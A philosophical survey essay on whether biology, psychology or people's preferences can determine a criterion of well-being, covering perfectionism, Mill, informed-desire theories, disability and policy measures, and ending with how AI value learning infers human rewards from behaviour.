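Copp and Sobel's most general objection applies even to nonhuman animals. Hursthouse suggests that her four ends have scientific standing, but scientists with different purposes would evaluate the same animal differently. An evolutionary biologist might say that an animal functions well when it maximises its expected genetic contribution to later generations, which may mean sacrificing itself for close relatives and doing nothing for the species. A naturalist might judge parrots by the birds of their historical range, even if parrots like those would not thrive where escaped parrots now live. And a vet who cared about animals for their own sakes might regret that a bird risks its life by giving alarm calls, even though the calls help the flock.

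The philosopher William FitzPatrick makes the evolutionary version of this objection. Natural selection favours traits that help genes replicate, and an animal's welfare affects the process only when it contributes to that replication. If we derive our ends from our biology, it is arbitrary to stop at welfare and not go on to gene replication. Williams likewise notes that evolutionary biology is directly concerned with fitness, meaning how likely an individual is to leave offspring, and not with how well the individual's life goes.

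Foot could reply that she was asking what part a trait plays in a creature's life, not why it evolved. Copp and Sobel answer that she must then explain why this way of evaluating animals is the right model for evaluating people. They suspect that she chose it because it suits her view of moral evaluation. If so, comparing people with animals may help clarify her moral views, but it can't support them against someone who prefers a different comparison.

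Of the scientists in these examples, the vet comes closest to caring about well-being, since she wants what is good for the animal itself. But she still has to judge whether a long life in a cage is better for a parrot than a short one in the forest, and knowing the parrot's life cycle may not be enough to decide that.

Copp and Sobel also ask why the species should be the relevant kind. Each of us is a human being, but also a mammal, a rational agent and a creature that can suffer. *Prudential Perfectionism* (2024), for example, takes the good for any *x* to be flourishing as an *x*, and applies this to people as valuers instead of as humans. On this view, a being from another planet that valued things as we do would have a similar good to ours, while on Hursthouse's its good might be quite different. Biologists can say which kinds we belong to, but they have no test for which one determines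 our good.

### Psychological health

Williams thought that if any science could show each person how to live well, it would be a branch of psychology. Such a theory would have to be independent of ethical assumptions, deal with the complicated parts of human personality involved in ethical life, give definite results, and turn out to favour living ethically. Some psychoanalytic theories seem to show that a decent life is part of being happy, but they may do so because they already contain ethical thought. Williams added that this probably makes them better at helping patients, but it disqualifies them as foundations for ethics.

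If psychological health is defined without ethics, as the absence of misery, rage, loneliness and despair, health and goodness do not always go together. Williams says that many people are horrible because they are unhappy, but others are miserable because they try so hard to be generous. A few are horrible and, "by any ethological standard of the bright eye and the gleaming coat, dangerously flourishing". Defining health as an integrated personality has the same problem, since the best way to integrate some people would be to make them more ruthless.

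Williams's discussion of a suicidal teenager shows how hard it is to do without a standard of healthy functioning. Susan has just tried to kill herself and does not care that things will look different in three months. If we keep her alive, she may agree in six months that we acted in her interest. But her later agreement can't be the whole reason for thinking we did, because a person brainwashed by a religious group would also be grateful afterwards. Williams suggests that Susan's case differs because despair has temporarily taken away a general capacity we expect people to have, the capacity to recognise what is good for them. The convert's only "incapacity" before the brainwashing was a failure to see the merits of that particular group.

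This account of the two cases is persuasive, and it draws partly on facts about human beings. Psychologists can discover how long such despair usually lasts and what else it prevents people from doing. But Williams calls the idea of functioning he relies on "normative". Someone has to judge that despair is an incapacity and not, as Susan might say, a clear view of her situation. Williams finds it hard to believe that an account of human nature would single out one kind of ethical life unless it was already an ethical theory. He does not claim to have proved that a value-free psychology of well-being is impossible, and says it would be silly to try to settle the matter in a few pages.

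### How perfectionists choose the essential capacities

Some perfectionists are more ambitious than Foot or Hursthouse. They want to rely on a factual account of human nature and only one evaluative principle, that developing and exercising the central human capacities is good for people. Thomas Hurka, whose 1993 book is the best-known defence of this approach, looks for capacities essential to human beings as living things. Bradford looks for characteristic capacities and includes the will among them.

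Kitcher (1999), in *Essence and perfection*, charged that perfectionists use their prior values to select the "essential" capacities. The suspicion is understandable, because a list of human properties compiled without regard to ethics would include many that do nobody any good to develop, and perfectionists have adjusted their theories to exclude such properties. George Sher, himself a perfectionist, admits that it would be circular to say both that activities are valuable because they exercise fundamental capacities and that capacities are fundamental because exercising them is valuable.

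von Kriegstein explains what is at stake. Recent perfectionists have increasingly defended the theory by pointing to its results. It is supposed to explain why knowledge, achievement and other familiar goods belong on a list of what makes life go well. That would be impressive if the list emerged from an independent account of human nature. If perfectionists adjust the account until it produces the list, the match is guaranteed and is no evidence for the theory. He cites Dale Dorsey's contention that we would never change our considered judgments about well-being to fit a metaphysical account of human capacities, however convincing that account might be.

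He also argues that the theory can't explain the value of knowledge and achievement, two goods its defenders favour. Suppose a detective reasons perfectly from planted evidence. She has exercised her reason as fully as a colleague who reaches the truth, but she doesn't have knowledge. Similarly, even the most determined and intelligent effort is not an achievement if it fails through bad luck. So if the good is the exercise of capacities, success adds nothing to it. Perfectionists can accept this conclusion, and von Kriegstein thinks they should, but most people would say that the Wright brothers' flight was worth more than an equally skilful failure.

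None of this refutes the principle that exercising our central capacities is good for us. Hurka spends the first part of his book arguing for it directly, and it is reasonable to adjust the details of a theory we have independent reasons to believe. But a direct argument for the principle is an argument about value, and anatomy and psychology become relevant only once it has succeeded.

### Genghis Khan and the unhappy philosopher

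In *Well-Being and Virtue*, Haybron (2007) rejects the principle itself. He argues that being an excellent human being is different from doing well, and that a person can rate high on one and low on the other.

He starts with Williams's flourishing villain. An Aristotelian can answer that a person who cares about nobody leads a stunted life, and Haybron accepts that many people share this intuition. It shows at most that well-being requires *some* moral commitment. A successful slaveholder in the American South might have had a loving family, a comfortable life and the approval of his neighbours. Haybron cannot see why he must have been worse off than an equally rich, loved and comfortable man who never wronged anyone. Genghis Khan had tens of millions of people killed, largely with the blessing of his culture's moral code, and his life seems to have gone well by his own standards. (In case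 the history is less convenient than this, Haybron offers the equally ruthless Shmengis Khan, whose family and friends never wavered.)

Hursthouse and others might reply that no decent parent would want such a life for a child. Haybron agrees, but points out that parents want more than well-being for their children. They also want their children to be good, whether or not being good benefits them. Some parents would say that being good is itself a benefit, so what parents want does not by itself settle whether being good is part of well-being.

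Sumner gave a case without wickedness, in which a talented but miserable philosopher gives up his career for an easygoing life where he exercises his capacities much less but is far happier. He seems better off. Aristotelians can reply that he was never exercising his capacities excellently, because virtue involves taking pleasure in what one does. Haybron answers that Sumner needs only the claim that the philosopher exercised them *more* before he quit. He adds that pleasure can't matter that much to virtue, since washing a leper out of compassion and duty is virtuous even if one doesn't enjoy it.

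Haybron thinks that well-being consists in fulfilling one's nature, by which he means what the individual is like, including her emotional dispositions, rather than what is characteristic of the species. A researcher could study those dispositions directly but would still have to decide which of them belong to a person's nature and which are only habits.

### Must an account of human nature be neutral?

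Many of these objections assume that an account of human nature is useful only if people with different values could all accept it. McDowell does not want such a neutral account. He is inclined to read Aristotle as using "human nature" in a "value-loaded" way, so that mentioning it is a sort of rhetorical flourish added to an already complete conclusion. Martha Nussbaum, replying to Williams, also argues that an account of human nature can be sound without being neutral. She thinks we learn what belongs to our nature partly by asking which capacities a life must have for us to recognise it as human, and that this recognition involves our values.

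People seem to use facts about the species when they judge how someone is doing. Haybron, who rejects Aristotelian theories, grants that blindness seems a great loss whatever the blind person wants, and says this may be the theories' chief selling point. We don't pity people for being unable to fly, and the obvious difference is that humans can typically see and can't typically fly. But typicality alone doesn't explain these judgments, since most people also have an appendix and we don't think someone born without one has missed out. We care about the typical features that we think make life better, and some blind people would dispute whether sight is as important as sighted people suppose.

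McDowell and Nussbaum are right that an account isn't false just because it contains value judgments. Facts can also correct it. If someone believed that solitude was the natural human condition, studies of isolated children should change her mind, if she already regarded their distress and stunted development as bad for them. But she would then be using other value judgments to test a criterion, which is compatible with premise 4. McDowell thinks Aristotle rightly did not expect the function argument to settle most disputes about what our function is. The argument therefore won't settle the dispute between someone who counts knowledge as a constituent of well-being and a hedonist who doesn't.

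### Basic psychological needs

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is a scientific account related to these views. According to the theory, people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Roughly, they need to act willingly rather than under pressure, to be effective at what they do, and to feel close to other people. People can suffer from lacking one of these even if they don't want it, as they can with a vitamin. For example, a recluse who says he has no use for company may still be lonely.

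To identify a need, psychologists test whether satisfying it raises well-being and frustrating it lowers well-being. They can't run this test without a measure of well-being. Nutrition researchers also relied on a criterion of well-being to identify vitamins, but in extreme cases nobody disputed it. Sailors who went without fresh fruit got scurvy, and people could tell that bleeding gums and early death were bad for the sailors before anyone had heard of vitamin C.

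With psychological needs, the choice of well-being measure can affect which candidates pass. Suppose a psychologist proposed open-mindedness, which is not one of the theory's needs. In the study by Margolis and colleagues, it correlated fairly strongly with eudaimonia and hardly at all with life satisfaction, so it would look promising only if she measured well-being as eudaimonia. The test can also be circular. Ryff's scales, like Jahoda's criteria before them, include autonomy and mastery of one's surroundings. A psychologist who uses such scales to measure well-being should expect autonomy and competence to pass, because they are in effect already part of the measure.

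She can reduce this problem by using several measures that do not mention the needs. If autonomy, competence and relatedness raised scores on all of them, in many cultures and in experiments as well as surveys, that would be strong evidence that they are widespread causes of whatever the measures have in common. Schools and employers could act on that evidence without deciding between hedonism and its rivals. But, as in the example of friendship, the test could not show whether autonomy is a constituent of well-being or only a cause of it.

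The needs would not rule out Williams's flourishing villain either. A gangster may run his own affairs, be very good at extortion and have devoted friends. Anyone who denies that he is doing well has to appeal to something besides his needs.

### Would a healthier immune profile show which life is better?

A blood measure might seem to avoid these difficulties because it does not depend on how people describe themselves. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues (2013) gave adults a questionnaire about hedonic and eudaimonic well-being and examined gene activity in immune cells from their blood. They reported that higher hedonic scores went with a pattern that researchers associate with stress, in which genes involved in inflammation are more active and genes involved in fighting viruses are less active. Higher eudaimonic scores went with the opposite pattern.

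Nicholas Brown and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the data and rejected the conclusion. They argued that the questionnaire did not properly separate the two kinds of well-being, and that the statistical method was so unreliable that it could produce apparent effects even when they sorted the questions into arbitrary groups. Fredrickson's team defended its work. If the critics were right about the method, the original analysis gave no good reason to think the two kinds of well-being differ in their effects on the immune system.

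Even with the blood test, the researchers relied on questionnaires to decide who had which kind of well-being, so the usual doubts about self-reports applied to this study too.

If the finding had held up, and better experiments had shown that a sense of purpose causes the healthier pattern, people would have had a new reason to look for purpose. Inflammation can contribute to disease, and almost every theory of well-being treats disease as bad for people, at least because it causes other harms. Even a hedonist could have recommended purpose as doctors recommend exercise, because it helps people live longer and enjoy more. But to conclude that purpose is a constituent of well-being, and that pleasure is a lesser one or not one at all, a researcher would have needed the further premise that whatever is better for the immune system is a larger part of the human good. Few people would accept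 that premise if the results had been the opposite. An Aristotelian who learned that purposeful people had more inflammation would probably have said that a worthwhile life can be hard on the body, as night shifts are for nurses.

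## Letting people's own preferences decide

Researchers would not have to choose a criterion of well-being if the people they study could choose one for them. They could ask people what they want for its own sake, or which of two lives they prefer after trying both. What people prefer is a matter of fact, so if this method worked, researchers could use data to decide between rival criteria, and premise 4 of the argument about criteria would be false.

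### Mill's two tests

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is likewise that people desire it. He concluded that each person's happiness is a good to that person, because each person desires his own happiness.

Moore objected that a visible thing is one that people can see, whereas a desirable thing is one that they ought to desire, just as a detestable thing is one that they ought to detest. Mill could answer that he called desire evidence of what is desirable and never claimed that "desirable" means "desired". We also rely on eyesight even though it is fallible, but we can check it by touching things. It is harder to say what would show that most people were wrong to want to be richer than their neighbours.

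To show that only happiness is good in itself, Mill also had to show that people want nothing else for its own sake. He called this "a question of fact and experience". He admitted that some people want money for itself, but he thought that something that brings happiness can become part of it. These people first wanted money for what it would buy, he explained, and came to associate it so closely with those things that having it became part of their happiness.

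But Mill also held that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, so no survey could refute his claim by finding someone who wanted something other than happiness. Suppose a woman wants to know whether her husband is faithful, although she expects the truth to make her miserable. Mill could say that she finds the idea of not knowing painful, and he could explain any other desire in a similar way.

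Under Mill's other test, one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If these competent judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill expected them to favour the pleasures of the intellect, and thought a fool who disagreed did so because he knew only his own side of the question.

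### Before anyone counts the votes

Suppose 100 people have read a lot of poetry and watched a lot of television, and 60 of them now prefer television. Mill knew that some people enjoy intellectual pleasures when young and give them up later. He said they had lost the capacity for these pleasures, often through lack of time or opportunity, and so could no longer compare them with other pleasures. If that is true of 30 of the 60, and we exclude their preferences, poetry wins by 40 votes to 30.

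Mill may be right about many of them. A nurse who comes home exhausted every night for twenty years may no longer be able to concentrate on a poem. But a lifelong scholar may have lost the capacity to enjoy a quiz show, and if the same rule removes 15 scholars from the 40, television wins by 30 to 25. Whoever applies the rule has to distinguish people who have lost a capacity from people who have changed their minds. They can't treat a switch away from poetry as proof of a lost capacity, because then poetry would win whatever people preferred.

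Someone also has to decide which preferences concern the voter's own good. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, observes that people want to live in a just world and want their favourite team to win, and it is not obvious that they are better off whenever they get what they want. A man who would rather look after his sick father than travel may think that caring for him makes his own life better, or that it makes his life worse but he ought to do it anyway, or he may not know which. A researcher who classifies his answer for him uses her own view of what his good includes.

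Preferences may also need to be weighted. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), most desire theorists agree that satisfying a stronger desire benefits a person more, but they agree less about whether it matters how long the desire lasts. They could therefore disagree about whether a smoker benefits more from satisfying strong, brief cravings or a mild, constant wish to be healthy.

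People also choose differently in different settings. Some diners take whichever is at the front of the counter, the fruit or the cake. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, asks whether economists can avoid paternalism when people's preferences are neither consistent nor stable. She discusses the economist Robert Sugden's objection that earlier attempts assume there is a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences economists can recover by removing the person's mistakes. The diners' behaviour doesn't show whether putting the cake at the front distorts what they want or reminds them of it. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers this objection and four others. He concludes that economists are justified in relying on informed preferences, though he grants that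 theories based on them still face significant difficulties.

Even if everyone agreed on who could vote and what they were voting on, a majority vote might not produce a verdict. Suppose three competent judges rank three goods.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Friendship | Knowledge | Pleasure |
| Omar | Knowledge | Pleasure | Friendship |
| Jean | Pleasure | Friendship | Knowledge |

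Two of them prefer friendship to knowledge, two prefer knowledge to pleasure, and two prefer pleasure to friendship. Whichever good a researcher puts first, a majority prefers another. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. One could reasonably conclude that friendship matters most for Ruth and pleasure for Jean, and that there is no common ranking to find. But this view abandons Mill's idea that some pleasures are better than others whoever has them.

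### What people would want if they knew more

Many philosophers who identify well-being with satisfied desires count only the desires people would have under better conditions. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who defined a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he considered only his own existence. This definition separates what people want from what they have reason to want. Because it refers to reason, an observer would need to know what reason recommends before applying it.

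In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton offered a version that mentions only information. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse, whereas clear fluids would help. If he knew everything about his body and circumstances, he would want his actual, ignorant self to drink clear fluids, so on this view they are what is good for him. Facts about digestion correct his preference without anyone having to judge what he ought to want.

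The example works well because Lonnie already wants to feel better and only lacks information about how. Choosing between whole lives is harder. David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected in the 1990s that a fully informed adviser would have to know what every possible life is like from the inside. But part of the experience of living in a closed religious community may be not knowing what life outside is like, and an adviser who remembers both lives cannot remember that ignorance without being influenced by what she has since learned. The order in which she samples the lives might also affect which she prefers. Philosophers can add that she must be open-minded, or that earlier experiences must not distort her judgment, but then they have to say what counts as a distortion. Rawls's grass-counter is a problem for a different reason, because he already has all the information.

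Some theories of this kind also face a charge of circularity, the subject of *The Circularity of Welfare Judgements* (2025). One example is a theory of Dorsey's, discussed by Kelley (2021) in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, on which something is good for a person to the extent that she would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is good for her. If "good for me" just means "what I would believe to be good for me", then her belief that music is good for her is a belief about what she would believe about what she would believe, and so on without end. If it means something else, her belief seems to be about a further fact, and she could be wrong about it.

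Dorsey could answer that his theory, like the discovery that water is H₂O, is not about what words mean. But someone wondering whether to devote her life to music would still have no basis for deciding, because on his theory the only thing for her to find out is her own verdict.

Such theories can also lead to paradox. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* imagines that nine of Pythagoras's judgments about his own good are satisfied, and that he also judges it good for him to have fewer than ten satisfied. If this tenth judgment is satisfied, he has ten satisfied judgments, which makes it unsatisfied, but if it is unsatisfied, he has only nine, which makes it satisfied. The paradox affects only people with peculiar opinions, and a small change to the theory might resolve it.

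Garcia (2024) argues in *Circular Definitions of 'Good' and the Good of Circular Definitions* that a circular definition can still be illuminating. His example is the claim that a thing has value if it is a fitting object of certain attitudes. Learning that goodness and fitting attitudes go together may well teach us something about both. But it would not help a researcher decide whether contentment or self-knowledge matters more, since she would have to know which attitudes are fitting.

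Reichlin himself avoids the circle by treating desires as evidence of what is good, and not as what makes it good. He holds that something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

- most people want it most of the time
- most people who have it welcome it, even if they did not want it before
- the satisfaction it brings lasts
- people who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it
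- people miss it deeply when they lose it

He thinks friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health all pass. Shy people who make a friend often discover they had been missing something, and healthy people learn the value of health when they fall ill.

Psychologists could investigate all these conditions, so Reichlin's proposal comes closer than Sidgwick's to getting a criterion from data. But choosing the conditions requires a judgment about value. Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such is an objective good, because it generally does not provide lasting satisfaction. A hedonist would sooner give up the third condition than deny that pleasure is good. Reichlin also treats stamp collecting as an achievement but not counting blades of grass, since a goal must have "a recognizable place in human life". Yet someone might be satisfied counting grass for decades and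 distraught if he had to stop, so excluding it depends on an opinion about which projects are worth having.

Reichlin allows that some reasonable people may try one of these goods and never come to value it. He thinks this does not make it less good, although it may be worth less to them. They may feel alienated from what is supposed to be good for them, which critics often regard as a fatal objection to objective theories. Alwood replies in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory must allow for such alienation. Lonnie, for example, may feel nothing for clear fluids. Even so, people who disagree with the majority about their own lives raise a serious question about what the majority's preferences are evidence of.

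### Disability and the two readings of a high score

Reichlin says becoming deaf or blind can be severely impairing, partly because it can take away basic aesthetic pleasures. People who lose their hearing may well miss it, but people born deaf never had it to lose, and some of them do not want to hear. So whether hearing passes the test of loss could depend on whom researchers ask.

Disabled people often rate their lives higher than others expect. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox* (1999), and 54 per cent of those with serious and persistent disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues repeatedly asked dialysis patients and healthy people how they felt at that moment, and found no evidence that the patients were in worse moods.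 Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis did not foresee this.

Richard Lucas found less encouraging results in *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007), which used German and British surveys that follow the same people from year to year. People's life satisfaction fell substantially when they became disabled and recovered little afterwards. His results may differ from Riis's partly because Riis measured mood and Lucas measured satisfaction, and partly because they studied different conditions.

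Suppose wheelchair users rate their lives at 7.5 out of 10, and other people expect they would rate theirs at 4 if they needed a wheelchair. A critic might say that the wheelchair users have adapted by lowering their standards, so the 7.5 makes their lives look better than they are. A defender of the rating might reply that wheelchair users know better, because they live this way and the others are guessing. Both accept the two numbers, but the critic needs a standard other than satisfaction to call the 7.5 too high, such as the view that being able to walk is good in itself. The defender has to assume that a person's own satisfaction is what counts, or that it is a reliable sign of what does.

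Some of this dispute is factual. If healthy people predict that dialysis would leave them in a bad mood most of the day, and patients are not in a bad mood, the prediction is wrong on any theory of well-being. For a hedonist, that settles the question, because a good mood is just as valuable if it results from adaptation. Researchers can also investigate whether patients who give a rating of 7 mean "good for someone on dialysis". These findings would not change the mind of someone who thinks that dialysis makes a life worse by limiting what a person can do.

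The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave a well-known reason to doubt that contented people are doing well. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although the widows were typically more deprived. Sen thought that people with little hope of anything better learn not to complain, and may even learn not to want more. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in rural India, without a reliable supply of clean water, who did not think of their situation as wrong until a government programme encouraged them to. She therefore judges people's situations by a list of capabilities, or things they should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and taking part in politics.

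Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a way of being different and does not by itself make people worse off. She accepts that it can make some things harder, and that prejudice and badly designed buildings add to the difficulties. She objects that people who attribute disabled people's contentment to adaptive preferences have assumed that disability is bad, which is what they needed to show. She compares being disabled to being gay. A gay man may have had a harder life than his straight brother and still be glad to be gay, and few people would now dismiss his gladness as an adaptive preference.

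Barnes's objection is stronger in disability cases than in Sen's. A doctor could examine Sen's widows and find illnesses they had not reported, so they could be mistaken about a fact. Many of Nussbaum's women wanted more once they learned more, and a theory of informed desire can explain why their earlier contentment was a poor guide to their well-being. A wheelchair user, by contrast, already knows that she can't walk. But some deprived people might also learn everything about their situation and still accept it. To say that they are badly off, Nussbaum has to rely on her list, and Barnes's opponents are in the same position when they say this of disabled people.

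Mill's test seems to favour Barnes, because people who became disabled as adults have lived both ways and most of their critics have not. But people who recover have also lived both ways. In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, in which the bowel is diverted to an opening in the abdomen, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. Former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or current patients may have forgotten how much easier life was before. Diaries kept at the time could help show who remembers correctly. If both groups remember correctly and still disagree, Mill would have to side with the majority, and the verdict would depend on how many colostomies surgeons had reversed.

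### Preferences as evidence for policy

Governments could try to use preferences without claiming that well-being consists in satisfying them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that choices can be evidence of what is good for people, whatever well-being turns out to be. Hersch explains in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that this requires people to have true beliefs about their options, judge competently what is good for them, and choose with their own good in mind. Hausman relies on platitudes about well-being, rather than a theory, to tell when these conditions hold. One such platitude is that a man buying heroin for the tenth time this week is not a good judge of his own interests.

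Hersch objects that platitudes can support other measures just as well. Suppose the residents of a town vote for a new shopping centre, but surveys in similar towns suggest that people are more satisfied where planners have kept the old market. The residents seem informed and sensible, and the people surveyed seem honest, so the vote and the surveys both look like good evidence. A planner can't use Hausman's account to decide between them. There may also be cases where no measure meets the conditions for relying on it, and then the account leaves her with no measure to use. It can still help her reject bad evidence, such as choices made by people a salesman has deceived, but Hersch is right that it doesn't resolve the conflicts that made neutrality attractive.

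The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot propose letting people's choices set the weights in an index of well-being. For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), they compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists. They then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that would change several aspects at once. If people tend to accept a small loss in one aspect for an equally small gain in another, they reveal that the second matters more to them. The researchers used these choices to estimate the relative value of a small improvement in each aspect. Happiness and life satisfaction received high weights, but so did aspects involving family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values.

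Benjamin, Heffetz and Kimball had found a similar pattern with Alex Rees-Jones in 2012. In hypothetical choices, people usually chose the option they thought would give them greater subjective well-being, but there were systematic exceptions, some of which reflected a concern for purpose, control over their lives, social status or their families' happiness. The same four economists then surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students' rankings and their predictions of how happy or satisfied they would be implied different trade-offs, for example between prestige and other features of a job. Predictions of life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than predictions of happiness did.

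This method would give the psychologist in the invented example her weights, but only by making preference her criterion for well-being. A hedonist could say that medical students who choose prestige over happiness are making a mistake, and the survey couldn't show that he is wrong. The researchers also have to choose the items on the list, and these can overlap. If a woman values being satisfied with her life partly because she values her family and her health, an index that includes all three may count the same good more than once.

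In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) defend "pragmatic subjectivism". They argue that respect for persons forbids governments to assume any view of well-being, and that policy should promote what its intended beneficiaries see as good for them. That would be pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. Haybron and Tiberius rely on people's "personal welfare values", the values people see as bearing on their own well-being, rather than on mere preferences.

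Pragmatic subjectivism leaves more to the individual than most desire theories do. Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) points out that on those theories people do not decide what makes their lives go well. If a committed hedonist wants some things besides pleasure, desire theories imply that getting them makes her better off, even if she thinks they do her no good. Under pragmatic subjectivism, the government should promote her pleasure.

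Hersch thinks that this approach is either unnecessary or not neutral. All the main theories agree that health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering are important for most people, so a government can use any of them on those matters. When the theories disagree, somebody has to separate a person's welfare values from her other values, as with the man who looks after his father. Haybron and Tiberius postpone that task. They also suggest that people's values are not usually badly mistaken, and Hersch asks how anyone could know this without a standard to judge those values by. Kwarciński similarly concludes that pragmatic subjectivists can avoid discussing the concept of well-being in theory but not in practice.

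A government might instead base its measures on whatever philosophers agree about. Van der Deijl (2017), in *Are Measures of Well-Being Philosophically Adequate?*, argues that although philosophers disagree about what well-being is, they agree on some principles relevant to measurement, and that current measures fail to respect these principles. If so, that is a good reason to improve the measures. But two measures could respect every agreed principle and still weight contentment and knowledge differently.

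Hersch proposes a compromise that combines a central commitment he identifies in each family of theories. Mental-state theories hold that only experiences count, desire theories that only what the person endorses counts, and objective theories that only what really happens counts. He therefore suggests that policy should treat well-being as "endorsed veridical experiences". He compares this to offering volleyball to three friends, one of whom wants a ball game, another a game without physical contact, and the third a team sport.

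Hersch claims only that the compromise is useful, not that it is true, and it would be easier to defend publicly than pure hedonism. But it is stricter than any of the theories it combines. If a researcher's work leads to a cure and she never hears of it, the cure doesn't count towards her well-being. The pleasure a man takes in a marriage he wrongly believes to be faithful doesn't count either, though a hedonist would count it in full. A baby's comfort may not count unless babies can endorse things. Hersch thinks the most promising measure would be an index with a part for each requirement, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each part.

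### Deferring to people out of respect

Hersch's demand for a standard is a good reply to the claim that people's values are the best available evidence of what is good for them, but a weaker reply to the claim that governments should defer to those values out of respect. Suppose an adult refuses a blood transfusion because of her religion. Her doctor may be certain that she is making a terrible mistake about her own good and still think that he has no right to treat her by force. His reason is about what he may do to her, so he can hold it without a theory of well-being and without thinking that her values are usually correct.

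Haybron and Tiberius appeal to both evidence and respect for persons, and the appeal to respect is stronger. It also suggests a way to separate welfare values from other values, since a government could ask people to make the distinction themselves. Their answers might be confused, but the government would also need a justification for overruling them. Respect for persons is a value judgment, but it concerns how to treat people, so a hedonist and an Aristotelian can both accept it without changing their minds about what makes a life go well.

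Respecting people's own values gives less guidance about people who cannot say what they value, such as infants and people with advanced dementia. A nurse choosing a baby's treatment has to rely on some view of what is good for babies. Respect also does not provide a common scale for comparing benefits to different people. Suppose a government can either increase one citizen's pleasure or help another to perfect her violin playing. We can tell from each citizen's values that she would benefit, but not which of them would benefit more. Tossing a coin, holding a vote or giving each of them an equal budget may be fair, but the government still would not know which option would do more good.

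Deferring to people also requires deciding which people to defer to. Health economists often value treatments by multiplying the years they affect by a rating in which 1 is full health. Suppose the public rates life in a wheelchair at 0.6 and wheelchair users rate it at 0.9. Ten more years of life for a wheelchair user then count as 6 healthy years on the public's rating and 9 on the users'. Restoring the ability to walk for ten years counts as 4 on the public's rating and only 1 on the users'. Compared with the users' rating, the public's therefore gives more weight to cures and less to keeping wheelchair users alive. One could argue that the users should decide because the lives are theirs, or that taxpayers should because they pay for the treatment. Either argument might settle which rating a hospital should use without showing how well wheelchair users are doing.

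## Learning human values from behaviour

Computer scientists also try to infer what people want from their choices. They would like artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act on human values, but nobody knows how to write those values down as a complete set of instructions. Many researchers therefore have the system infer them from examples of human behaviour. This is called value learning. If it worked, an AI system might seem able to discover what is good for people without anyone first defining what that is.

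### Two ways of learning from choices

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to get a high total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. If a driver always brakes early, for example, the machine might infer that she highly values keeping her distance from other cars.

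In preference training, chatbot developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

Both methods require an assumption about how people's choices are related to what they value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality:

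*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β*U*(*c*))

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability that a person chooses option *c*, *U*(*c*) is the value she expects from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best option. With two options, she takes the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more value she expects from the first than from the second.

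Suppose a diner takes cake on 73 per cent of days and fruit on the rest. The formula then implies that β*d* is about 1. If β is 1, cake is worth one unit more to her than fruit, and if β is 0.5, it is worth two units more. But if β is −1, cake is worth one unit less to her, and she tends to choose what she likes less. Researchers sensibly rule this out by assuming that β is positive, but they make that assumption before observing her choices. The formula also treats her mistakes as random. If the canteen always puts the cake at the front and she takes whatever is nearest, the formula will imply that she prefers cake.

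### Many wants fit the same behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could learn without such assumptions. They imagined that it already knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, so it had nothing more to learn from observation.

They treat a person's behaviour as the result of applying a planner to a reward function. The reward function represents what she wants, and the planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her intelligence, habits and biases. The machine is given only the behaviour and has to infer both. Similarly, someone told only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they are, for example, 3 and 4 or −3 and −4.

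Suppose the diner now always takes cake. At least three pairs of reward function and planner explain this.

| Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Cake |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Cake |

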